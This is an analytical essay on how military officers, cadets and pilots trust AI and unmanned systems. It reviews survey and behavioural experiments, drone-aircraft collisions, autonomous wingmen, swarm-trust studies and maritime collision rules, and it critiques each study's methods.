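The results suggest that officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the difference between it and US regulation (0.67 against 0.66) was not statistically significant. Whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference. It also did not matter which other countries had adopted it, even if one of them was China.

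One weakness of the experiment is that it told officers the outcome before asking how much they trusted the system. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. A commander must make that decision before knowing how many people the system will kill, but these officers already knew. Their low rating for a system that had killed a thousand civilians may therefore reflect disapproval of the result as much as any expectation about the next mission.

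Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield in his Modern War Institute article, and about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to respond to a crisis, in the 2026 paper. Both publications describe the same colleges, month and nine features and quote several of the same comments, so they appear to report a single experiment.

The battlefield interpretation fits the questions better. The officers rated a technology used by forces in a war, and the scenario specified a platform, a level of precision and a number of casualties. They were not asked to imagine a president or a general taking an AI's advice about whether to fight. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, because senior officers are responsible for connecting battles to strategy, and he invites those who disagree to repeat the survey with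 explicitly strategic scenarios. Officers in his own second experiment responded differently to tactical and strategic uses, which is some reason to disagree.

### About one hundred officers

The conjoint experiment produced more than 800 ratings from slightly fewer than 100 people. Collecting several ratings from each person measures the participants' attitudes more precisely but provides no more information about anyone else. Lushenko's statistical tests account for the repeated ratings but cannot correct for who took part.

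Lushenko surveyed a convenience sample of officers he could reach, not a random sample of the armed forces. He says in the Modern War Institute article that his respondents do not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. War college students are experienced officers whom their services have selected for further education. Sergeants and junior officers, who would operate many of these systems, might answer differently.

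The small sample weakens comparisons between officers more than the main comparisons, because every officer rated many kinds of system with randomly assigned features. For example, Lushenko finds that officers who favoured congressional approval for the use of AI also trusted it more, but only at the looser 10% significance level. With this many comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

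In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. This isn't obviously good, because less accurate systems misidentify more targets and the cadets have less experience of the consequences of misidentifying a target.

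### Supporting a system without trusting it

In the second experiment, each officer read one scenario and then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it. Four of the scenarios combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, and a fifth, the baseline, specified neither. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals, which is close to what other researchers call confidence.

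Officers reacted worst to AI that makes strategic decisions under machine oversight. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower and support 18.3% lower. When humans oversaw the strategic AI, trust was still 10.5% lower than the baseline.

The result was different when machines oversaw tactical decisions. Lushenko calls this "minotaur warfare", after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs the humans. An AI might, for instance, tell a patrol where to go and what to attack. Support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5% higher than the baseline and significantly higher than trust in it, a combination Lushenko calls a "trust paradox".

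Supporting a technology without trusting it needn't be very paradoxical. A colonel might vote to fund software that directs patrols because she thinks it will be reliable in five years and the Army will only learn how to use it by trying. She thinks the Army should develop the software, but she doesn't trust how it would perform now and wouldn't let it direct her own soldiers tomorrow. An officer in Lushenko's conjoint experiment similarly wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

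In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko offers another explanation, that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their superiors describe AI as decisive. This would be worrying, since officers with good reasons for doubt might keep quiet. But the experiment did not measure pressure from superiors, so its results cannot show whether officers are going along with the generals or, like the colonel, making a reasonable bet.

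Fear of falling behind rivals is another possible motive. Officers who believed that the United States must adopt AI because other countries are adopting it tended to trust the technology more. Yet in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that a rival had the system did not raise their trust. Perhaps people already enthusiastic about AI are more inclined to believe in an arms race.

Finnish officers show a similar gap between support and reliance. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, or 69% of those they invited. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in decisions. By autumn 2025, most thought the armed forces should use it as widely as possible, partly because they believed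 restrictions would give the enemy an advantage. But many who wrote comments said they would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield only if it had been thoroughly tested and its workings were understandable.

### The West Point experiment

Surveys record how much people say they trust a system. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) point out in *Trusted Partners* that researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, such as whether people act on a system's advice. They explain that people who trust a capable system too little waste it, while people who trust a poor one too much depend on it when they shouldn't. Calibrated trust avoids both problems because it matches the system's reliability.

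*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured this kind of behaviour among cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory international relations course in May 2025, 236 took part. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

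Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and randomised whether the advice was right.

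In this experiment, automation bias means changing one's answer to follow wrong AI advice, and algorithm aversion means failing to follow correct AI advice. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

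The first two percentages for each group are shares of all these rounds, including those where the other kind of error was possible. The last row covers only rounds where the AI was wrong, and comes from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

Cadets and civilians reported almost the same general trust in AI, with average scores of 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1. A person's trust score did not help predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The trust questionnaire alone would therefore not have revealed the difference in behaviour between the two groups. Its questions were about AI in general, including whether AI is exciting or sinister, so a question about this particular adviser might have predicted behaviour better.

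Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6% with one described as still in training, while the civilians' rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). This looks like calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. However, because Kahn and colleagues randomised the accuracy of the advice, the "extensively tested" advisers should have been wrong about as often as the others. In real life, cadets can calibrate their trust only as well as the information they are given about testing allows.

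### Did nearly half reject good advice?

The figures for algorithm aversion seem alarming, but they probably include a lot of agreement. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer. She has not rejected anything. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted every easier round with AI advice. There were 236 cadets with five such rounds each, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice:

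236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

That is very close to the 516 rounds in the results. About half of them (258) should have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77%), the AI agreed with an already correct answer in about 199 of those 258 rounds. Only about 30 of the 229 cases of "aversion" would then be real rejections of correct advice. The practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers may have been worse in the experiment itself. But even if only 60% were right, agreement would account for about two-thirds of the cases.

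So the experiment does not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. It also provides little evidence on whether cadets and civilians are equally averse to the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

A better test of algorithm aversion compares how people respond to the same advice from an AI and from a human. Neither group showed aversion on this test. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an AI and 6.1% with a human analyst, while civilians changed theirs in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

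### When rejecting advice is right

Even when an officer really does reject correct advice, it is not always an error of judgment. Suppose two lieutenants use an AI that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right 70% of the time. Working alone, Reyes is right 80% of the time and Shaw 60%, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Because every aircraft is either friendly or hostile, exactly one of them is right whenever a lieutenant and the AI disagree.

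Reyes is right and the AI wrong for 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of aircraft, and she is wrong and the AI right for 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. For Shaw, the same calculation gives 18% and 28%.

| Out of 100 aircraft | Reyes | Shaw |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 38 | 46 |
| Lieutenant is right | 24 | 18 |
| AI is right | 14 | 28 |
| Correct if the lieutenant always keeps her own answer | 80 | 60 |
| Correct if she always follows the AI | 70 | 70 |

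If they know nothing else about an aircraft, Reyes should reject the AI's advice when it contradicts her own answer, and Shaw should accept it when it contradicts his or hers, even though the AI is equally reliable in both cases. Reyes will reject correct advice 14 times, and a researcher would record each of these as algorithm aversion, but she cannot distinguish them from the 24 times when she was right to refuse. She could do better still by following the AI only when she is unsure of her own answer.

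The consequences of a mistake matter too. If Reyes thinks an aircraft is hostile and the AI identifies it as friendly, the odds are still 24 to 14 that she is right. But she might reasonably hold fire, because there is a 37% chance that she would be shooting down her own side. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

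This calculation bears on the West Point results. In the practice rounds, civilians were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The cadets had more to lose by following advisers who were right only about half the time. Some of the civilians' automation bias could therefore have been a reasonable response to knowing that they were guessing. A gap between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

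Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A fairer test would randomly give half of a class the training before the experiment. Horowitz also told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

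### From experiments to conduct under fire

The West Point experiment is better evidence of behavior than a survey because participants had to act on the advice. But the cadets earned only a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives were at stake. Lushenko likewise notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. These experiments do not show whether a tired officer is more likely to accept the AI's answer because checking takes effort or to cling to her first impression.

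Real systems may also encourage more automation bias than the one at West Point. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen an AI identify 500 vehicles correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully. West Point's advisers were wrong about half the time, so participants never saw the consistent accuracy that might have made them complacent. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which an operator misses a threat because the system gave no alert.

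The largest military experiment on the subject, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), used more realistic equipment, testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations. Higher stakes may explain the contrast with West Point, since the Israelis were judging strikes that could kill bystanders, while the cadets were only identifying aircraft.

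Yet the Israeli military's reported conduct in Gaza seems to suggest the opposite. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the paper that mentions reports that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve some suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants. The reader wonders whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. That is possible, since an experiment gives people a reason to look careful.

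Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the approvals are better evidence of the commanders' rules than of how much individual operators trusted the machine.

Commanders' rules can override attitudes in either direction. An operator who dislikes AI may still approve its targets because her orders set a low threshold for approval and a long target list, while an enthusiast may have to check every target twice. Speed has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if those twenty people are sceptical,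 they have much less time to act on their doubts about any one target.

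## Sharing air, sea and ground with manned platforms

A helicopter pilot may not want a drone in the valley she flies through, even if it only carries blood to a field hospital. She objects to sharing the valley, so she would probably be satisfied if the drone kept to the next one. This differs from the objection that it is wrong for machines to kill, which would apply to an armed drone in any valley.

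People who dislike working near unmanned systems may fear a collision, or fear that someone will mistake the machine for an enemy or that it will mistake them for one. They may expect it to distract them from their own work. Or they may doubt that it will act as expected in a manoeuvre that depends on everyone doing so.

| Objection | Evidence that would justify it | Main remedies | Drawback of the remedies |
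|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | More collisions and near misses per hour of shared operation than among crewed platforms | Separation; sensors that detect and avoid traffic | Less close cooperation; unwanted evasive turns |
| Mistaken identity | More identification errors when unmanned systems are present, including under jamming | Electronic identification; shared tracking | Signals that an enemy can detect or jam |
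| Added workload | Crews doing their own jobs worse while directing machines | Fewer machines; simpler displays; more autonomy | Less benefit; less control |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Machines departing from the plan, or crews failing to foresee what they will do | Fixed rules; displays of what the machine intends; joint training | Less flexibility; more to watch |

Measures to reduce a pilot's workload conflict with measures to make drones more predictable. A fighter pilot directing three drones can reduce her workload by letting them make more decisions, but then she knows less about what they will do next. If each drone reports its planned actions, she can predict its behavior better but has more to read.

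### The collision over Sharana

On 15 August 2011 an American C-130, a large transport plane, was descending towards Forward Operating Base Sharana in eastern Afghanistan when it collided with an RQ-7B Shadow, an Army reconnaissance drone. The plane weighed about 145,000 pounds and the drone 375. According to The Washington Post's *War zones*, the Shadow hit the left wing between two propellers and jet fuel poured from the gash. The crew shut down one engine and landed within two minutes, and nobody was hurt. About 50 seconds later the drone's operator radioed the tower that he had lost track of it. The controller told him that a C-130 had hit a drone, which he suspected was the operator's.

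The Shadow's crew was probably not at fault for the collision with the C-130. sUAS News' *C130 and RQ 7 collision, fingers pointing at C130 crew* (2011) reported that Colonel Robert Sova, who managed drone capabilities for the Army's training command, said within weeks that the Shadow had been where it was supposed to be and the C-130 had not. Sova had an interest in defending the drone. Citing an unnamed source, sUAS News' *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (2013) said the investigation had found that the C-130 departed from procedure and overtook the Shadow, and that those managing the airspace were also at fault. The Air Force censored the official cause in the records it gave The Washington Post, but they show that the controller, a civilian contractor, was temporarily demoted and had to retrain. Two Pentagon officials told the newspaper that the drone operator was not to blame.

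The accounts also disagree about height. The finding in sUAS News puts the Shadow at 4,500 feet above the ground, while the Post puts the collision at a quarter of a mile, or about 1,300 feet. The lower figure fits better with a landing less than two minutes later, although pilots in Afghanistan sometimes descended steeply to avoid being shot at. The confusion may come from the first reports, where an official described the Shadow as holding "4,500 ft. off the end of the runway", which could be a distance along the ground.

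The accident still led the Army and Air Force to agree on new safety procedures for drones that autumn. The two services had long argued about where and when Army drones could fly, and StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2011) reports that the collision strengthened the Air Force's case.

There is a reasonable case for restricting drones after an accident that a crewed plane may have caused, though doing so seems unfair to the drone crews. If one of two aircraft has to take the longer route or the greater risk, it makes sense to choose the one with nobody aboard. An anonymous reader of the 2011 article, who claimed hundreds of hours of flying in the region, wrote that drones should give other aircraft a wide berth "BECAUSE THEY ARE NOT MANNED". He also complained that drones were mostly not where controllers said they were. That is hard to check, but the case for restricting drones doesn't depend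 on who was at fault.

The Shadow also had little chance of avoiding the collision. Most remotely piloted aircraft at the time carried neither radar nor an anti-collision system, so a drone approached from behind depended entirely on the other crew and the controller to prevent a collision.

### How often do drones hit crewed aircraft?

American military drones very rarely collided with other aircraft in mid-air, at least up to 2014. A Washington Post investigation identified 418 major crashes of these drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, but officials knew of only two mid-air collisions, one of them between a helicopter and a small hand-launched drone in Iraq. The armed forces had by then flown drones for more than 4 million hours, which works out at roughly one collision every 2 million hours.

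That rate is a poor guide to what would happen if drones and crewed aircraft mixed freely, because the services had mostly kept them apart. It also leaves out near misses. A fair test of the objection would divide collisions and near misses by the hours that drones and crewed aircraft spent close together, which the Post's figures do not allow.

The 418 crashes are poor evidence of collision risk too, since most of these drones hit the ground. Over the five years before the investigation, Reapers had 3.17 of the most serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.96 for the F-16. This suggests that Reapers broke down or crashed more often than F-16s, but an engine failure a hundred miles away doesn't endanger an F-16 pilot. Lost links are a better reason for concern, because a drone that has lost contact with its crew may not respond to a controller's instruction to move. Links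 failed or dropped out in more than a quarter of the worst crashes.

Crewed aircraft also collide with each other. In December 2014 a C-130 and a smaller transport, a C-27J, collided over North Carolina, and both landed safely. The U.S. Air Force's *Report details causes of December mid-air collision at Pope* blames both crews for not looking out properly and for relying too much on their collision alert systems. Having a crew on board therefore does not guarantee a proper lookout, and automatic warnings can make crews look out less.

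### Keeping machines and people apart

The oldest remedy is to keep manned and unmanned systems apart. Controllers can assign drones and crewed aircraft separate altitude blocks, or close a zone to everyone else while a drone works there. Commanders can also set a stand-off distance that an unmanned system must keep from people and vehicles.

Altitude blocks work well for aircraft that stay at one height, but every aircraft has to climb and descend through heights assigned to others. *Flying the crowded skies* (McClellan, 2016) describes a near-collision at Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, where helicopters crossed a reporting point at 3,800 feet on their way in and drones were meant to fly at 10,000 feet. One night a Predator that had just taken off passed directly over the reporting point as it climbed to its assigned height. The pilot of an incoming medical helicopter saw lights, could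 not tell whether they were on the ground, and began to climb without asking the tower. The two aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other, almost head-on, at about 4,600 feet.

Afterwards the airfield required drones to climb straight ahead to 10,000 feet before turning towards their destination. This keeps them away from the reporting points, but the long climb may take them in the wrong direction and use extra fuel and time.

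Closed zones can make testing more expensive. In 2022, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restrictions on flying unmanned systems alongside crewed aircraft meant that only one unmanned vehicle at a time could fly over the US Navy's Atlantic Test Ranges in Maryland, according to ASDNews' *Manned/Unmanned Teaming Made Safer With Naval Aviation's New* (2022). Six squadrons had to schedule their test flights around that limit. Navy engineers built a ground-based system called Guardian to detect nearby traffic and help drones avoid it. They hoped that FAA certification would make testing the MQ-25 Stingray, the Navy's refuelling drone, faster and cheaper.

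Keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart in combat has little downside when the drone's job is far from the crewed aircraft anyway. A jet crew that sends a drone thirty miles ahead to jam a radar benefits from the distance, because the drone takes the risk. In one U.S. Marine Corps example, a Venom helicopter crew directed a small attack drone to its target while staying further from the enemy's air defences. Sergeant Matthew Pocklington approved of the tactic because it let the Marines keep supporting troops on the ground "rather than putting our Marines in harm's way". His reason is sensible, but he was quoted in an official Marine Corps article, which was unlikely to print a complaint, and he did not have to fly in formation with the drone.

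Keeping manned and unmanned platforms apart sacrifices much more when both have to be in the same place. A transport plane and the drone that guards its airfield, for example, both need the air near the runway. This seems to have been the problem at Sharana, if the reader who wrote that the Shadow was holding so close to the field to protect the base is right. Moving it away would have removed the danger to the C-130 but also some of the base's protection.

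### Knowing whose drone it is

Separating aircraft also requires someone to know where they all are. A Marine quoted by Defense One (2024) said that his unit's systems did not necessarily communicate with those of the colleague who kept aircraft apart, and that Marine Corps systems could not easily track crewed and unmanned aircraft together. He thought the problem could be solved, since anyone can track civilian airliners online.

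A military drone is harder to track than an airliner because a signal that reveals its position to friendly forces may also reveal it to the enemy. An infantry squad may also launch a small drone at short notice without informing anyone. An air-defence crew then sees an unknown object approaching and has to guess whether it is friendly.

A Marine officer named Pruden said that 40% of the drones "knocked out" by Israel were cases of friendly fire. The quotation comes from iSideWith, a discussion website that does not name the original report, so the number deserves little weight. If it is roughly right, drones are the aircraft most often hit by mistake. But gunners who often shoot at their own drones may also shoot at a friendly helicopter, and gunners told to hold fire because most drones are friendly may let an enemy drone through.

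Showing that drones cause friendly fire against people would require evidence from incidents or exercises in which crews misidentified crewed platforms more often when drones were present. Askonas and Howard's friendly-fire figures for drones come from remotely piloted aircraft, so they do not measure how well software would tell a friendly jet from a hostile one.

### What fighter pilots said

Researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at eleven US Air Force units about flying with automation. The F-16 pilots had flown an average of 836 hours and the F-22 pilots 372. The pilots read short descriptions of two future systems and named the biggest barrier to trusting each. The researchers defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party when there is some risk and little ability to monitor that party.

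One system, automatic air collision avoidance, predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and steers the pilot's own aircraft away if a collision is about to happen. It had already flown in tests. The other, an autonomous wingman, was then mostly an idea. It would fly itself and follow general orders from the pilot leading the formation.

| | Automatic collision avoidance | Autonomous wingman |
|---|---|---|
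| Main barriers, F-16 pilots | Reliability, data links, interference with flying | Workload, reliability, no human decision-maker |
| Main barriers, F-22 pilots | Interference with flying, disadvantage in combat | Workload, no human decision-maker, coping with new situations |
| Other worries | Dodging into another aircraft in close formation | Hacking, accountability, the wingman hitting the pilot |
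| Benefits they saw | Last-ditch protection | Less risk to pilots, extra weapons and sensors, jamming of air defences |

Many pilots worried that collision avoidance systems would stop them from flying close to other aircraft. Fighter pilots do this deliberately when they practise short-range dogfights or inspect each other's aircraft for battle damage. A system that pulled away each time would be a nuisance in training and possibly fatal in combat. Engineers can make the system wait longer before it acts, which reduces false alarms but leaves less time to avoid a real collision.

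The pilots already had automatic systems to keep them from flying into the ground, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examined test pilots' trust in one of them. The problem is easier with ground collisions, because pilots seldom intend to fly within a second of hitting the ground.

The pilots worried most that leading the wingman would add to an already high workload. They also doubted that it would make good decisions in a difficult situation without a human aboard. Some feared that it would collide with them, but this was not one of the main barriers. These concerns understandably differed from those about collision avoidance, where pilots asked whether a system with a single function would work reliably and otherwise leave them alone. Because a wingman would do many things, they wanted to know what its goal would be.

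These interviews are good evidence of what worried the pilots, but not of how much it worried them. Asking for the "biggest trust barrier" assumes that there is one, and even a pilot who would happily fly with the wingman could name something. Pilots may also doubt the wingman because it could take their work, though someone mainly worried about being replaced would be unlikely to complain about workload.

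After the interviews, most of the pilots could talk to an expert on collision avoidance. When the expert played a video of a successful test, in which two aircraft passed close together at high speed, the researchers saw trust rise almost immediately, though they describe this as an anecdote. The rise is encouraging but also slightly worrying, because one success shows that the system can work but not how often it fails. The researchers sensibly recommend showing pilots videos of failures too, even if trust falls as a result.

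Other aviators also stress predictability. A 2022 article for the U.S. Naval Institute argued that aircrew rely on colleagues and aircraft they expect to perform in a "predictable, consistent, and effective manner". It also used the phrase "warm and fuzzy", as strike controllers had about pilots. In Germany, Weigand and Embacher, in *The Next Generation Cockpit*, collected fighter pilots' opinions on future cockpits and on working with unmanned aircraft. The pilots appeared to value communication from the drone, which is some evidence that Americans are not alone in wanting to know what a machine will do.

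### A contrast from civilian student pilots

A small civilian study bears on whether pilots would object less to drones that stayed out of their way, although its participants had no combat duties and no drones to direct. Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, reports that Selim Ozyurek surveyed 52 pilots at a Michigan flying school, who averaged about 168 flight hours. They imagined two flights in a small Cessna in clear weather, with civilian drones flying in the same region but in separate airspace. People piloted the drones remotely in one scenario, and the drones were autonomous in the other.

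The students' willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the remotely piloted and autonomous scenarios. Ozyurek rightly calls this result "inconclusive" rather than evidence that younger pilots don't mind autonomy. Everyone read the remotely piloted scenario first, and the sample was small. The scenarios also removed most of the reason to object, because it hardly matters to a Cessna pilot who is flying drones that are somewhere else.

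A 2022 study of 380 American pilots by Vempati, Woods and Winter, which Ryan also describes, looked at sharing airspace with highly automated passenger aircraft. Professional pilots were more willing to fly around these aircraft when a pilot was aboard than when someone monitored them remotely. The contrast with Ozyurek's study fits the idea that pilots care about who is in control mainly when they have to share space. But the two studies also made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. Ozyurek compared two kinds of aircraft with nobody aboard, while the 2022 study compared having a pilot aboard with having a monitor on the ground.

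### When one drone in a group fails

A fighter pilot who leads several drones has to judge whether to trust the others when one proves unreliable. Earlier laboratory research, mostly with students, had found that people who saw one unreliable component tended to lose trust in reliable ones as well. Psychologists call this the pull-down or contagion effect. It might lead a pilot to stop using three good drones because of one bad one.

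Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory's Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. All the drones worked properly in two missions, and one made errors in the other four. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper that describes the design before the data were complete, explains that the faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the radio. At the end of each mission, the pilots chose one drone to strike an important ground target and rated their trust in each drone and the mental effort it had demanded.

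The faulty drone did not significantly lower trust in the other three, but it demanded more effort than the reliable ones. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out the pull-down effect, since a modest loss of trust in the good drones could easily have gone undetected. Lyons says the finding needs replication. The fault was also mild, because the drone only lagged and then caught up. A drone that turned across the formation might change how a pilot feels about all of them.

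It isn't obvious that trusting the other drones is always correct, either. A bent control surface affects one aircraft, but a software fault may affect every aircraft with the same software. Suppose each drone normally fails on 5% of strikes, and on 25% if its software contains the fault that made the first drone lag. A pilot who thinks a local defect and a shared fault equally likely should expect each of the others to fail this often:

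(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 25%) = 15%

She should therefore trust them less than she did before take-off. Whether the pull-down effect is a bias depends on the cause of the fault, which a pilot in flight will seldom know. A message such as "left sensor failed" would help her more than a general warning light.

### Directing a combat drone from a fighter

By late 2026 American fighter pilots had begun controlling drones in flight, something the interviewed pilots had only imagined. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older combat drone, over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs, the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44, but did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The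 First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot then directed a YFQ-44A in flight in early October. The pilot gave general tactical orders, and the drone's software determined how to carry them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

This was real progress, but with only one drone. The Air Force has not said clearly how many drones each pilot will direct. Past suggestions range from three to eight, according to Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026). Earlier research on drone operators put the limit for active control at about four per person, beyond which the operator took too long between actions or lost track of events. A pilot who gives general orders has less to do per drone than an operator who steers each one, but she is also flying a fighter.

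Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised the same concern at a conference on 1 December 2026. He said operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load", and connecting everything would "risk drowning people in the data". He compared the interface he wanted to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. Cropsey offered no measurements, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in a programme his own office oversees. His concern also matches the one pilots ranked highest before these aircraft existed.

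In the simulator study by Lyons and colleagues, pilots reported how much effort they felt they were making, which is useful but may not show when their performance starts to suffer. Stronger evidence would come from giving pilots the same mission with no drones, then two, then four, and recording how often they miss a threat or make an error in their own flying.

Collision also remains a concern. Colonel Derek Brannon, who plans the future of Marine Corps aviation, said in 2025 that his service still had a lot to learn about simply flying a drone next to an F-35 "and not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* quotes him and also describes a well-known test in which AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in a mock dogfight against a crewed one. The two aircraft exchanged data throughout, so the AI did not have to find the other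 jet with its own sensors, as it would have to if the link failed or the other aircraft were hostile.

### Can exercises build trust?

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, thinks pilots will come to trust drone wingmen through practice. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in July 2026 (Stassis, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). He recommended simulations and training exercises, and *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag* (MiGFlug, 2026) reports that he wanted the drones in Red Flag, the Air Force's best-known combat exercise. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, has said that pilots need to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones (UAS Vision, *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen*).

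On 3 December 2026, the US Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Flight trackers showed two of each design landing in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that even this journey required special clearances because the FAA limits unmanned flight, and that crewed planes almost certainly escorted the drones. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps run the unit preparing them for service, expected small steps like this to produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA".

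Exercises should help with workload and predictability. A pilot can learn in a few flights which orders a drone carries out incorrectly and how much of her attention it takes. In a simulator, she can make mistakes that would kill someone in real flight. If the drones perform badly, her trust in them should fall.

Exercises are much less informative about rare accidents. If a collision happens on a fraction *p* of flights, the chance of seeing none in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. So if four drones each flew ten times beside crewed fighters without a collision, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 7% of flights, a rate no air force would accept. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a collision. Simulators can provide thousands of flights cheaply, but a simulated drone has only the faults its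 programmers thought to include.

One successful exercise gives a pilot less evidence that drones are safe to fly beside than she may think. She would learn more from near misses, which are more common than collisions and often have the same causes.

### Ships and ground vehicles

Sailors and soldiers could raise the same objections, but fighter pilots' answers may be a poor guide to theirs. At sea, vessels avoid each other mainly by following common rules. The 1972 international collision regulations set out which vessels must give way, and require every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". An unmanned vessel has to do this with cameras, microphones and radar, and whether these satisfy the rule is debatable. Navies can put a few people aboard during trials, or keep the vessel away from busy waters.

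An unmanned vessel that obeys the collision-avoidance rules is predictable, which is mainly what nearby captains need. Obeying the rules can also make the vessel easy to obstruct, since a hostile fishing boat could repeatedly cross its path and force it to turn. A navy could program its vessels to give way less often in wartime, but then friendly captains would have more trouble predicting their movements.

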